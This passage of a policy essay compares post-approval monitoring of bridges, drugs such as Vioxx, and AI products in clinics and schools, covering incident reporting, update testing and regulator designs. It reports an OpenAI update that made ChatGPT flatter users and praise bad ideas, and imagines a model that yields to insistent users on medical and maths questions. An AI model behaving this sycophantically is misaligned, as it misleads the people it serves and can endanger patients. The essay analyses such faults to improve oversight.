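A certificate or licence describes a product as it was when tested. Bridges rust after approval, and drugs reach patients unlike those in the trials. The supplier of an AI tutor can replace the model behind it overnight. Bridge owners and drug regulators keep monitoring what they have approved, but both have still missed serious dangers.

### Inspection, load limits and closure

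American inspectors visit most road bridges every 24 months. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses that interval for routine inspections of the bridges it owns, and 60 months for underwater parts (USACE, 2026). The current national rule allows up to 48 months between routine inspections for bridges that meet set criteria, and requires a registry of certified inspectors (Federal Register, 2022). Some bridges need inspection every 12 months, according to ENR.

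Inspectors score the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports from 0 to 9. A score of 4 or lower on any of them means the whole bridge is rated "poor", which is a reason to repair it or watch it more closely but doesn't mean it is about to fall. Engineers separately calculate how much weight the bridge can safely carry. If that is less than the law lets trucks weigh, the owner must post a weight limit within 30 days. If the bridge can't safely carry three tons, the owner must close it.

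Officials can restrict a bridge without closing it. A regulator could similarly restrict an AI product, for example by allowing only adults to use it or by limiting it to writing drafts that a doctor reads before anyone acts on them.

### Minneapolis, 2007

On 1 August 2007, the centre span of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi. The collapse killed 13 people and injured 145, according to ENR's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse*. The bridge had no redundancy, so the failure of one critical part could bring down the span.

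The cause was a design error from the 1960s. Gusset plates are the flat steel sheets that join the beams of a truss, and some of the plates on this bridge were about half as thick as they should have been. NTSB (2008) blamed the designer, Sverdrup & Parcel, whose quality control had failed to ensure that anyone did the right calculations for the plates. The bridge stood for 40 years, during which renovations made it much heavier. On the day it fell, a repair crew had parked equipment and piled materials on the deck, including an estimated 99 tons of sand (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2008).

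Inspectors had rated the main structure as poor since 1991 and had visited every year since 1993. But they were looking mostly for rust and cracks, and the gusset plates matched the drawings. Photographs taken years before the collapse show some of the plates bowing, which nobody recognised as a sign of overload. When engineers calculated the bridge's safe load, they left the plates out, as was normal at the time, because they assumed the plates were stronger than the beams they joined.

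ENR reported that, after an early finding, Minnesota's governor said the flaw had nothing to do with inspection or maintenance. Neither caused it, but recalculating the plates before adding weight would probably have revealed it. The governor also ordered new load calculations for 23 similar bridges in the state, which was sensible because other designs might share the fault.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the I-35W bridge collapse, doesn't approve or inspect bridges. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, and its duties include judging how well government agencies protect safety, according to NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008). It can't fine anyone or write rules. American courts don't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. Because the board had no approvals of its own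 to defend, it could freely criticise federal and state officials for neglecting gusset plates.

### Vioxx

The FDA has no such outside investigator for medicines. It both approves them and judges whether they are doing harm. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, and companies must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. Analysts then look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Since the late 2000s the agency has built Sentinel, a network of insurance and hospital records covering many millions of people, in which researchers can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't. If the FDA finds a problem, it can add a warning, restrict who may prescribe the drug, or start proceedings to withdraw it, though more often the company withdraws the drug itself.

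Merck started selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as a gentler alternative to older arthritis drugs, which can cause stomach bleeding. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, confirmed the benefit for the stomach but also found about four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with the older drug naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. The FDA and Merck did not add the finding to the label until April 2002.

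The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied trial results to national prescription figures. Graham told the Senate that the officials who had approved a drug were reluctant to admit that it was dangerous.

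Ordinary doctors had little chance of noticing that Vioxx raised the risk of clotting. In the bowel trial, patients had 1.50 clotting events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 50 such patients on the drug would see an average of 0.75 events a year, and about half of those would have happened without it. Nothing in a patient's chart showed whether the drug had caused the event.

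### Why reports undercount harm

Doctors report a side effect only if they suspect the drug and have time to fill in a form. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, 60 reports would represent 1,000 cases. But the share reported varies widely between drugs and rises when a drug is in the news, so multiplying reports by a fixed number doesn't give a reliable count of cases. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

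Spontaneous reports work best for rare and distinctive harms, such as the birth defects from thalidomide, and work badly for common ones, such as heart attacks in older people.

Harm from bad advice is harder to trace than harm from a bad drug. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a headache, is told it is probably tension, and dies of a brain haemorrhage the next day. Her hospital record and death certificate will describe the haemorrhage, but nobody will connect it with the chatbot unless someone looks through her phone. The FDA's Sentinel system can't help because no insurer has a record of the conversation. A relative who knows about the conversation may not see a fault worth reporting, since the chatbot only failed to warn her.

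If a teaching AI harms a pupil's learning, there may be no event to report, only a disappointing grade a year later, which could equally come from illness, a change of school or dislike of the teacher. A school could detect the harm only by comparing groups of pupils, as researchers did in the Turkish trial.

The AI Now Institute calls doctors, insurers and whistleblowers a second line of defence that has made up for weak drug reviews. It sees little equivalent for AI, where few people have a professional duty to the person affected. Teachers do have such a duty, but they often don't know what answers a pupil gets from a chatbot at home.

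### What to collect about an AI product

According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the FDA's discussion paper suggests three kinds of monitoring: rerunning the benchmarks against pass marks set in advance, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and looking for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, records or the model change. The table adds other records that would help to interpret the results, and the reasons it gives are general.

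| What to record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version, instructions and data sources behind each answer | Whether errors began with an update | A model change that the supplier hasn't disclosed |
| Number of uses, by age group and language | Error rates instead of bare counts | Repeated use by one person with several accounts |
| A fixed test set, rerun on a schedule | A sudden change in the product | New kinds of question |
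| A random sample of conversations, read by independent experts | Errors that nobody reported | What the user did next |
| Corrections by staff, and complaints | Problems that users can see | Errors that users believed |
| Later outcomes, such as return visits or unaided test scores | Harm from advice that looked reasonable | Harm that takes years, or that has many causes |

Software can collect some safety data after release better than drug regulators can. A doctor who reports a side effect may have to guess when the patient took the last pill, but a report button in a chatbot could attach the whole conversation and the version number, if the user agrees. Logs also show the total number of uses, which reports of drug side effects don't include.

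Reading conversations is slow, though. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 discharge summaries a week, and the share with a serious error rises from 1% to 2%. A hospital that knew the old rate well would have to review about 1,000 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If its doctors read 100 a week, the review would take ten weeks, and by then the tool would have written about 1,000 more summaries with serious errors than at the old rate. Rerunning a fixed test set every night, as Innolitics has proposed, could catch an abrupt change much sooner. The FDA has also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. They might read every summary instead of one in a hundred, but Hall Render notes that somebody would have to evaluate the agents too.

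Hospitals and manufacturers disagree about who should monitor AI devices after release. In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in real use, including which data to collect and when people should review it (Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). It received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. The 2026 paper gives manufacturers the main responsibility, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers.

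Making the maker responsible for monitoring seems right as a starting point, since no one else can see faults across all its customers. But it relies on the hospital to learn what happened to the patient, so a contract between them would need to specify who sends which data to whom, and how quickly. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers should keep their products working well but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

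### Who must report an incident now

American device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. Doctors and patients can report if they choose to.

These rules work better for equipment that breaks down, such as a pump that stops, than for software that gives misleading advice. An AI device can give bad advice while working exactly as its maker built it, and a nurse may not think of that as a malfunction. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues studied the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess their safety. The system doesn't cover products that don't count as devices, including general chatbots and much of the software that advises doctors.

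Schools have even less incident reporting for AI. An English school must act when a child is at risk, and must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours about a data breach that puts people at risk. If an AI tutor encourages a pupil to starve herself, the school must protect her, but no national body collects reports about the tutor, so five schools could each deal with the same fault without finding out about the others. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including software that grades pupils, to report serious incidents, but a slow loss of skill is unlikely to count as one.

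The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, includes cases from medicine and education. It relies largely on news stories, so it helps readers learn what can go wrong but is of little use for estimating how often.

### Permission to change an approved product

The renovations in Minneapolis changed an approved design, and nobody checked how they would affect its weakest part. Drug regulation handles changes in a more orderly way. A company must get the FDA's approval before making a major change to how it produces a drug, notify the agency of a moderate change, and list a minor one in an annual report.

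The FDA is considering a similar range for changes to generative AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter, it runs from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Between the two is a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker lists future changes, with tests for each, and the FDA accepts the list. The first such plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress authorised them.

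In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a company whose software reads heart scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The company would state how many new scans it will test the software on and how accurate the software must be. It can release the retrained software without another submission if the software passes, and otherwise the old version stays in use. A change that isn't in the plan may need a new submission.

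Approving planned changes in advance works well when the maker knows what it will want to change. Hall Render points out that makers of generative AI often don't, because the next model may differ from the current one in ways that nobody can specify yet. A plan could specify the tests strictly and the change more loosely, for example by allowing any newer model that passes the same 1,000 cases. The founder of Innolitics described the plans to FDA advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". But a new model may fail in ways that the old tests don't cover.

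### An update that fixes 60 errors and creates 30

Suppose a maker runs the old and new versions of a discharge-summary tool on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right. The new version fixes 60 of the old version's errors and makes 30 new ones, so it gets 930 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
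| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Because both versions faced the same cases, the maker can use a paired test. McNemar's test ignores the 910 cases on which the versions did equally well and looks only at the 90 that changed. If the update made no difference on balance, each of those 90 would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

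A value that high would come up by chance about twice in 1,000 tries. The estimated improvement is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 4.8, so the maker has good evidence that the new version is more accurate on average.

The test treats all errors as equally bad. If the new errors are on average more than twice as serious as the ones the update fixed, the update does more harm than good. For example, it might fix 60 clumsy sentences but leave out 30 drug allergies. The new errors could also fall mainly on one group. If 24 of them were in the summaries of children, who made up 80 of the cases, 30% of the children's summaries would have got worse while the overall score went up.

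Users also get used to a product's strengths. A doctor who knows that the old version always copied allergies correctly may have stopped checking them, and so may miss errors in the 3% of cases that fail only in the new version. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that people can do worse after an update makes their AI adviser more accurate, if the new version fails where they had learned to trust the old one.

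So a doctor should read the 30 new failures one by one. At five minutes each, this would take two and a half hours, compared with about 83 hours for all 1,000 cases. The maker should also run each version several times, since some of the 90 changes may be random. A change control plan could then require that the average not fall and that no new failure be of a kind that could seriously hurt a patient. Forbidding all new failures would be too strict, since it would block nearly every update and leave the 60 old errors in place.

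In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. The company had no specific test for flattery. Its standard tests and small user trials had looked good, though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to restore the previous version within days, far quicker than most drug recalls, but the update had already reached a very large number of people.

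### When the model's developer makes the change

A maker can run these comparisons only if it knows that something has changed. Many medical products send each request to a model on another company's computers, and that company may alter the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. In its paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and judge whether they affect safety (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

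The device maker can start with its contract, which can let it pay to stay on a dated version and require notice before the developer changes or retires that version. Hall Render also recommends audit rights and a plan for what to do if the model becomes unavailable. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get all this. Developers also retire old versions, so a fixed version only postpones the change. Nightly tests are a useful backup because they don't rely on the developer to report changes.

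Existing quality rules fit generative AI devices poorly. Lenz explains that a maker must retest a device when its design changes, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger the test. Even a frozen model can, in effect, get worse when doctors adopt a new treatment guideline that was not in its training data.

The FDA has also proposed a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information. Device makers could refer to this information in their applications without seeing it. The file might describe the model's structure, the sources of its training data, its known weaknesses, its results for different groups of patients, and the notice of updates the developer promises to give. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

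Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy them, so it tells the FDA directly. The comparison works well for secrecy but less well for updates, because a capsule maker can keep the same recipe for years. A model developer's file could be out of date within months unless the developer had to report each new version.

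A master file could help the FDA trace a fault through every device built on the same model, much as Minnesota looked for bridges like the one that fell. But the FDA says model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small part of their business, and a file that lists a model's weaknesses could be used against them in a lawsuit. Innolitics thinks developers might take part to attract medical customers. If too few do, device makers could prefer models with a file, or the FDA could ask for more testing of products built on models without one.

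### Evidence before release or afterwards

The FDA is considering accepting less certainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Accelerated approval for drugs is a precedent, but companies have often been slow to finish the confirmatory trials it requires. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still lacked a completed confirmatory trial. Of those 104, 35 were past their planned completion dates, a few by more than five years, while some of the others were for new drugs whose trials were not yet due. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval at least five years before. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them, although the FDA had by then converted 29 to regular approval.

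Companies have a reason to delay confirmatory trials. A drug with accelerated approval is already earning money, and the trial can only preserve that income or end it. Patients are also less willing to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when they can get the drug from their own doctor. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA clearer power to require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and made withdrawal faster.

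An AI maker would face the same temptations, but monitoring an AI product can be easier than running a second trial. The maker can build the monitoring into the product, and the FDA could check that it works before release. The product could also stop working if the records stop arriving. Innolitics adds that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. That may be true, but the rule is needed for manufacturers that wouldn't. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to end up relying heavily on companies for updates. Companies would then be in charge of reporting bad news even though they have the most to lose from it. Independent reviewers could read the samples instead.

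The FDA may also lack the power to enforce the bargain. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas could need new legislation. However, an FDA official told the agency's advisers in 2024 that some generative AI products might have to go through the existing "de novo" process for new types of device, which lets the FDA attach special controls (RAPS). For those products, the controls could include a duty to monitor.

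Monitoring after release can justify a smaller study beforehand if it can catch errors before they cause serious harm. For AI that writes discharge summaries, the FDA could reasonably accept a smaller study, because each summary stays in the hospital's files and a reviewer can compare it with the patient's record the same week. A service that sets insulin doses also produces evidence quickly, because the patient measures her blood sugar again within hours. But one bad dose could kill her before anyone reviews the reading, so the dose limits would need full testing before release.

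Relying on monitoring after release works worst for a symptom checker that people use alone at home. The maker's records end with the conversation, so it may be unable to tell a user whose emergency was missed from one who was satisfied. An AI tutor has the same problem unless the school also tests its pupils without it.

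## Which regulators and evaluators would be needed

Monitoring does little good unless somebody has the legal power to act on what it finds. Suppose a clinic's symptom checker and a school's maths tutor run on the same model, and an update makes the model give in whenever a user insists. The checker starts agreeing with patients that their chest pain is only indigestion, and the tutor with pupils that 1/3 plus 1/4 is 2/7. In the United States, Britain and the EU, a regulator could order the symptom checker off the market if it counts as a medical device, but it is hard to name anyone who could do the same to the tutor.

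### Who can stop a product now

The FDA can refuse to authorise a device, order a recall if the device could cause serious harm, or ban it. These powers cover only products that count as devices, so they don't apply to the wellness products and doctors' software that the FDA exempts.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines itself, but private approved bodies, much like Europe's notified bodies, check the riskier devices before sale. Makers of the lowest-risk devices declare their own compliance, and a lot of medical software has fallen into that class under rules inherited from older European law. The MHRA can suspend sales of an unsafe device or order a recall. Under current EU law, more software needs outside assessment, and each member country's authority can take a device off its own market.

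Education has several bodies with partial powers. Ofsted inspects England's schools but not their suppliers. In September 2026 a report urged Ofsted to downgrade schools with weak AI strategies, according to *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026). That would give head teachers a reason to choose AI products carefully, but it would punish the school, not the supplier, for a bad AI tutor.

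Data protection regulators have strong powers, but privacy law does not require an AI tutor to teach well. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop using personal data. In 2023 Italy's data regulator used a similar power against ChatGPT because of how OpenAI handled personal data and because the company did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month.

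AI that marks exams in England already has something like a sector regulator, unlike AI that tutors students with their homework. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications there, told exam boards in 2024 that they could not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, and it can fine boards that break its rules.

| Body | Before people use the product | If the product proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
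| FDA | Must authorise many devices, including most AI ones that need review | Can order a recall or ban the device |
| MHRA | Registers devices; approved bodies check the riskier ones | Can suspend sales or order a recall |
| EU device authorities | Notified bodies check most software for diagnosis or treatment | Can withdraw the device from a national market |
| Ofqual | Sets marking rules for exam boards | Can direct or fine the board |
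| Ofsted | No role | Can criticise the school |
| Information Commissioner's Office | No approval; organisations must assess risky uses of data | Can fine the supplier or stop its use of data |
| Department for Education | Publishes guidance for suppliers | Can advise schools to stop using the product |

### Learner plates for medical AI

In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which a few companies at a time work out with the regulator what evidence their products need. The first group included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, and a Philips tool that drafts part of a radiology report. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The programme is a good way for a regulator to learn about a new technology, but it would be slow to cover a whole market.

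The MHRA set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) explains that its remit covered clinical practice, accountability and how hospitals govern AI, as well as devices. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that a call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. Because respondents chose to take part, that figure is a poor guide to general opinion. The commission also drew on polling and workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and wanted human oversight.

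It reported on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes four of the main recommendations:

- staged authorisations, like the L-plates on a learner driver's car, under which a new AI model would work under close supervision before getting fuller permission
- monitoring throughout a device's working life
- a way for the public to look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents
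- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

The L-plates resemble the phases of Utah's prescription pilot, whose contract set no pass marks. Without pass marks, there will be pressure to remove a product's L-plates just because it has had them for a while. The MHRA also hopes the stages will give British patients "world-first access" to promising models. Patients who go first take on more uncertainty, which is reasonable if they know this and the product is really supervised.

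The searchable safety record may be the most useful of the four. A hospital could see that another had reported a fault in the same product. English schools could not get this kind of information from the audit because it withheld suppliers' names.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. The company sells this monitoring, so it would benefit from the recommendation, but the sepsis tool at Michigan is independent evidence that a hospital should check for itself.

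### England's certification scheme for school technology

In early 2026 the UK government turned down amendments to a schools bill that would have set standards for educational technology. It promised only to "consider consulting" on certifying generative AI tools, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. Baroness Smith, speaking for the government, said that no single answer about a tool's effect on learning would hold everywhere or stay the same as the technology changed. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, replied that a product sold on its benefits to learning should have clear, independent evidence of them.

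Results vary by age and subject in trials of AI tutors, but a certificate could be limited to a stated use, as a drug's approval is.

By October ministers had decided to consult. Schools Week's *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (2026) reported that a government-funded pilot had found schools had a "persistent challenge" in working out which products would meet their needs. The Information Commissioner's Office had also found recurring gaps in suppliers' compliance. By November a minister was warning of an edtech "Wild West" for schools (Tes, *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister*).

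The consultation opened on 10 November 2026 and closes on 4 February 2027. The scheme would cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and the management information systems that hold pupils' records, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). It would also cover web filters and require suppliers to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

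The Department for Education would run the scheme, and suppliers would pay accredited assessors to examine their products. According to *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026), joining would be voluntary at first, but ministers may make it a legal requirement if too few suppliers take part. Compulsory certification is some way off, because the department must first finish consulting, start the scheme and see whether too few suppliers join.

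A voluntary certificate works only if customers ask for it. The suppliers with the weakest products have the least reason to apply, and a busy school may not notice that a certificate is missing. The department could create demand fairly cheaply by paying only for certified products in its own programmes, starting with the AI tutors it wants to offer to 450,000 pupils.

The certificate would cover safety rather than learning, much as American drug approval did before 1962. The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial might well have passed a check on harmful content, even though pupils who practised with it did worse in the exam. The department might count worse exam results as "developmental harm", but an assessor would then need results from a test taken without AI, which few suppliers have. The scheme would also do little about general chatbots on pupils' phones.

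Assessors would have to test the software as well as read about it. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that existing certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and policy statements, which its audits found to be a poor guide to the software. A flat fee for testing could also deter small suppliers. If a proper test cost £20,000, a supplier with 2,000 schools would pay £10 a school, while one with ten schools would pay £2,000 a school. If the department instead set the fee by the supplier's size and pooled the money, as in the Gujarat experiment, small suppliers could afford a proper test and no supplier could shop for a lenient assessor.

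Under England's product standards, the Department for Education makes the company that deals with the school responsible for assuring that requirements are met, including those that have to be met further up the supply chain. A small supplier, such as a six-person firm that sells a maths tutor, can test its own filters but can't easily check how OpenAI or Google trained the model. It will probably pass on whatever the developer has told it.

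The department is promoting AI tutors and would also decide whether to certify them. Even an honest minister who has promised tutors to hundreds of thousands of pupils would be reluctant to see their dangers, much as David Graham said of the officials who approved Vioxx. A separate body could at least run the appeals and investigate serious incidents.

A regulator would find it easier to withdraw a product's certificate than to notify the schools using the product. *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (2026), a government market study of more than 1,000 companies, notes that there is no single database of these companies or of how schools use technology. In 1937, FDA inspectors could at least trace Massengill's drug through the company's shipping records. The regulator could require certified suppliers to list the schools using each version of their products, which would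 cost very little.

### The American position

Congress has barred the federal Department of Education from controlling what schools teach or which teaching materials they choose. An American copy of the English scheme would therefore need either a new federal law or action by individual states.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims and enforces the privacy rules for children under 13. In 2023 it brought a case accusing Edmodo, a classroom platform, of collecting children's data without proper consent and using it for advertising. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the commission suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company had stopped operating in the United States by then.

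States have more room to act. Around 20 of them review textbooks before districts buy them, and a state board could in principle review AI tutors in the same way. But the board would have to learn how to deal with updates, since a printed textbook stays the same for years after approval. Some states, including California, also restrict what companies may do with pupils' data.

For now, American school districts can turn to private certificates. In April 2025 the nonprofit Digital Promise launched one called Responsibly Designed AI, developed with 39 people including district leaders, school staff and AI researchers (*A new certification to empower informed AI product procurement*, 2025). It may help districts narrow their list of products to consider, but the certificate is voluntary, and losing it would not remove a product from classrooms.

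In medicine, states regulate professional practice and the FDA regulates devices. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, except for limited support to licensed therapists, so a product can be lawful in Indiana and unlawful in Illinois. Rules for schools also vary by state, but there is no federal equivalent of the FDA for education.

### Europe's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act comes closest to treating clinics and classrooms under one law. It lists four high-risk uses in education:

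- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating in tests.

The second probably covers an AI tutor that scores a pupil and then decides which topic comes next. A chatbot that only explains photosynthesis when asked probably falls outside the list, but it could fall within it if its maker adds a progress score.

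The EU AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside assessor to review it, or if it is used for emergency patient triage, which is on the Act's own list. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

The duties were meant to start in August 2026 for uses on the Act's own list, including those in education, and a year later for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

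The later date for medical devices does less damage than the earlier one for AI tutors. A medical device already needs a notified body's certificate, so a patient loses only the additional protection of the AI Act. An AI tutor has no older product approval to fall back on. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned schools from using AI that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

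### What the general AI bodies can and cannot do

The bodies with the most skill in testing models have little to do with clinics or classrooms. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models, often before release, because developers let it. It can't demand access to a model or block its release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. Both concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their staff would probably be very good at finding out whether a model gives in to an insistent user, but would need a doctor to say which cases matter.

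The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Developers must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits, which should help the six-person tutoring firm. But the strictest duties apply to the most powerful models, and the Commission's code of practice for them lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. With those priorities, a model's tendency to agree with users about indigestion would probably get little attention.

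The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's term for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work before the standards for their audits are set, and their first job could be to help the companies prepare.

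These auditors could still help a hospital, for example by checking whether a developer tells its other customers about faults that one customer has found. But they will examine the developer, not the hospital's own product.

### One fault under three designs

Governments could arrange the testing in three broad ways. Each would deal differently with the fault discussed earlier, a model's tendency to give in when users insist.

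| | Sector regulators alone | One AI agency | Sector regulators with a shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | Nobody outside the developer, except through products | The agency | The shared evaluator |
| Who tests the symptom checker? | Its maker and assessors, for the health regulator | The agency, or its contractors | Its maker and assessors, for the health regulator |
| Who tests the tutor? | Its supplier and assessors, for an education regulator | The agency, or its contractors | Its supplier and assessors, for an education regulator |
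| Who sees the results? | Each regulator sees its own | The agency sees everything | Both regulators see the model results; each sees its own product's |
| Who can stop it? | Each regulator, for its own products | The agency, for the model and every product on it | Each regulator, for its own products |
| Who pays? | Makers and suppliers | Mostly developers, through fees | Developers for model tests; makers and suppliers for product tests |

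If there are only sector regulators, the health regulator asks the checker's maker for benchmark results, including how the product holds up under emotional pressure. If those tests reveal the fault, the regulator suspends the product and the maker complains to the developer. The school's supplier doesn't hear about the fault, because the first maker's test results are confidential and the health regulator has no duty to schools. The tutor keeps agreeing that 2/7 is correct until its own assessor happens to try insisting on a wrong answer.

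Having a separate regulator for each field has advantages. The health regulator already employs people who know that apparent indigestion can be a heart attack, and it can act immediately under existing laws. Separate regulators can also judge each product by the harm its failures could cause. A tutor that gives in to a student once in 50 arguments is a nuisance, but a symptom checker that gives in as often will eventually reassure someone who is having a heart attack. However, most countries have no equivalent regulator for education.

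**A single AI agency** would test the model before release, find the fault and tell the developer to fix it, so neither product would receive the bad update. That is clearly the best of the three outcomes, if the agency looks for this fault and can say how much of it is too much.

The second condition is the difficult one. A limit strict enough for chest pain would hold back a model that is good enough for teaching fractions or drafting letters, while a limit set for fractions would allow a model that could put patients at risk. To avoid this choice, the agency would also have to approve products, which would require doctors, teachers and child psychologists, most of whom the existing regulators would be trying to hire too.

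*Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on what foundation model regulation can learn from the FDA, makes a strong case for some of this. It would put the burden of proof on developers and let regulators examine the most important safety evidence themselves, with help from outside evaluators. Checks would continue throughout a model's life, with approval required at certain points. Compulsory industry fees would fund the checks, so that a developer could not choose its examiner or withhold its funding.

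The institute is right that reviewing only finished products comes too late to deal with a fault in the model those products share. Its plan is strongest on access, fees and continuing checks, all of which would work even without one agency in charge. The approval points are harder, because Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approving a general model apply to them.

**Sector regulators with a shared evaluator.** The evaluator finds the fault, measures how often the model gives in, and sends the same result to both regulators, so neither has to find the problem itself. Each regulator then decides for its own sector. The health regulator suspends the checker but lets hospitals keep using the model for letters that a doctor reads. The education regulator might let the tutor continue, with a warning to teachers and a month to fix the fault.

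The evaluator would have no approvals of its own to defend. The National Transportation Safety Board was in the same position, which helped it to criticise officials after the Minneapolis bridge collapse. The evaluator would need legal powers to require access to a model, pass confidential results to regulators, and publish at least its conclusions. The AI Security Institute either lacks each of these powers or has it only by agreement. Regulators might also have to answer the evaluator in writing. In the United States, the transportation secretary can reject the safety board's recommendations but must respond to them within 90 days.

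The weakness of this design is that it can leave a finding that neither office acts on. The evaluator can say it warned the regulator, and the regulator can say the warning was too technical to act on. After the Florida bridge collapse, it is also easy to imagine each office believing that the other had checked a critical part. A favorable report from the evaluator could also become an excuse for skipping the product test, although the report would not cover the tutor's filters or the hospital's records.

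### Staff and repeated work

Regulators already struggle to find people who understand both AI and medicine. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed device reviewers, including AI specialists, and within about a week asked some of them to return. Britain let its AI Security Institute pay well above ordinary civil-service rates. An education ministry is unlikely to hire 50 AI specialists of its own, and doing so would be wasteful.

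A rough calculation shows how much testing time a shared evaluator could save. Suppose a country has 200 medical and school products built on five models, and each model has three new versions a year. Each time its model changes, a product needs two weeks of general testing, such as checks against known attacks and changes of wording, and one week of testing for its own use.

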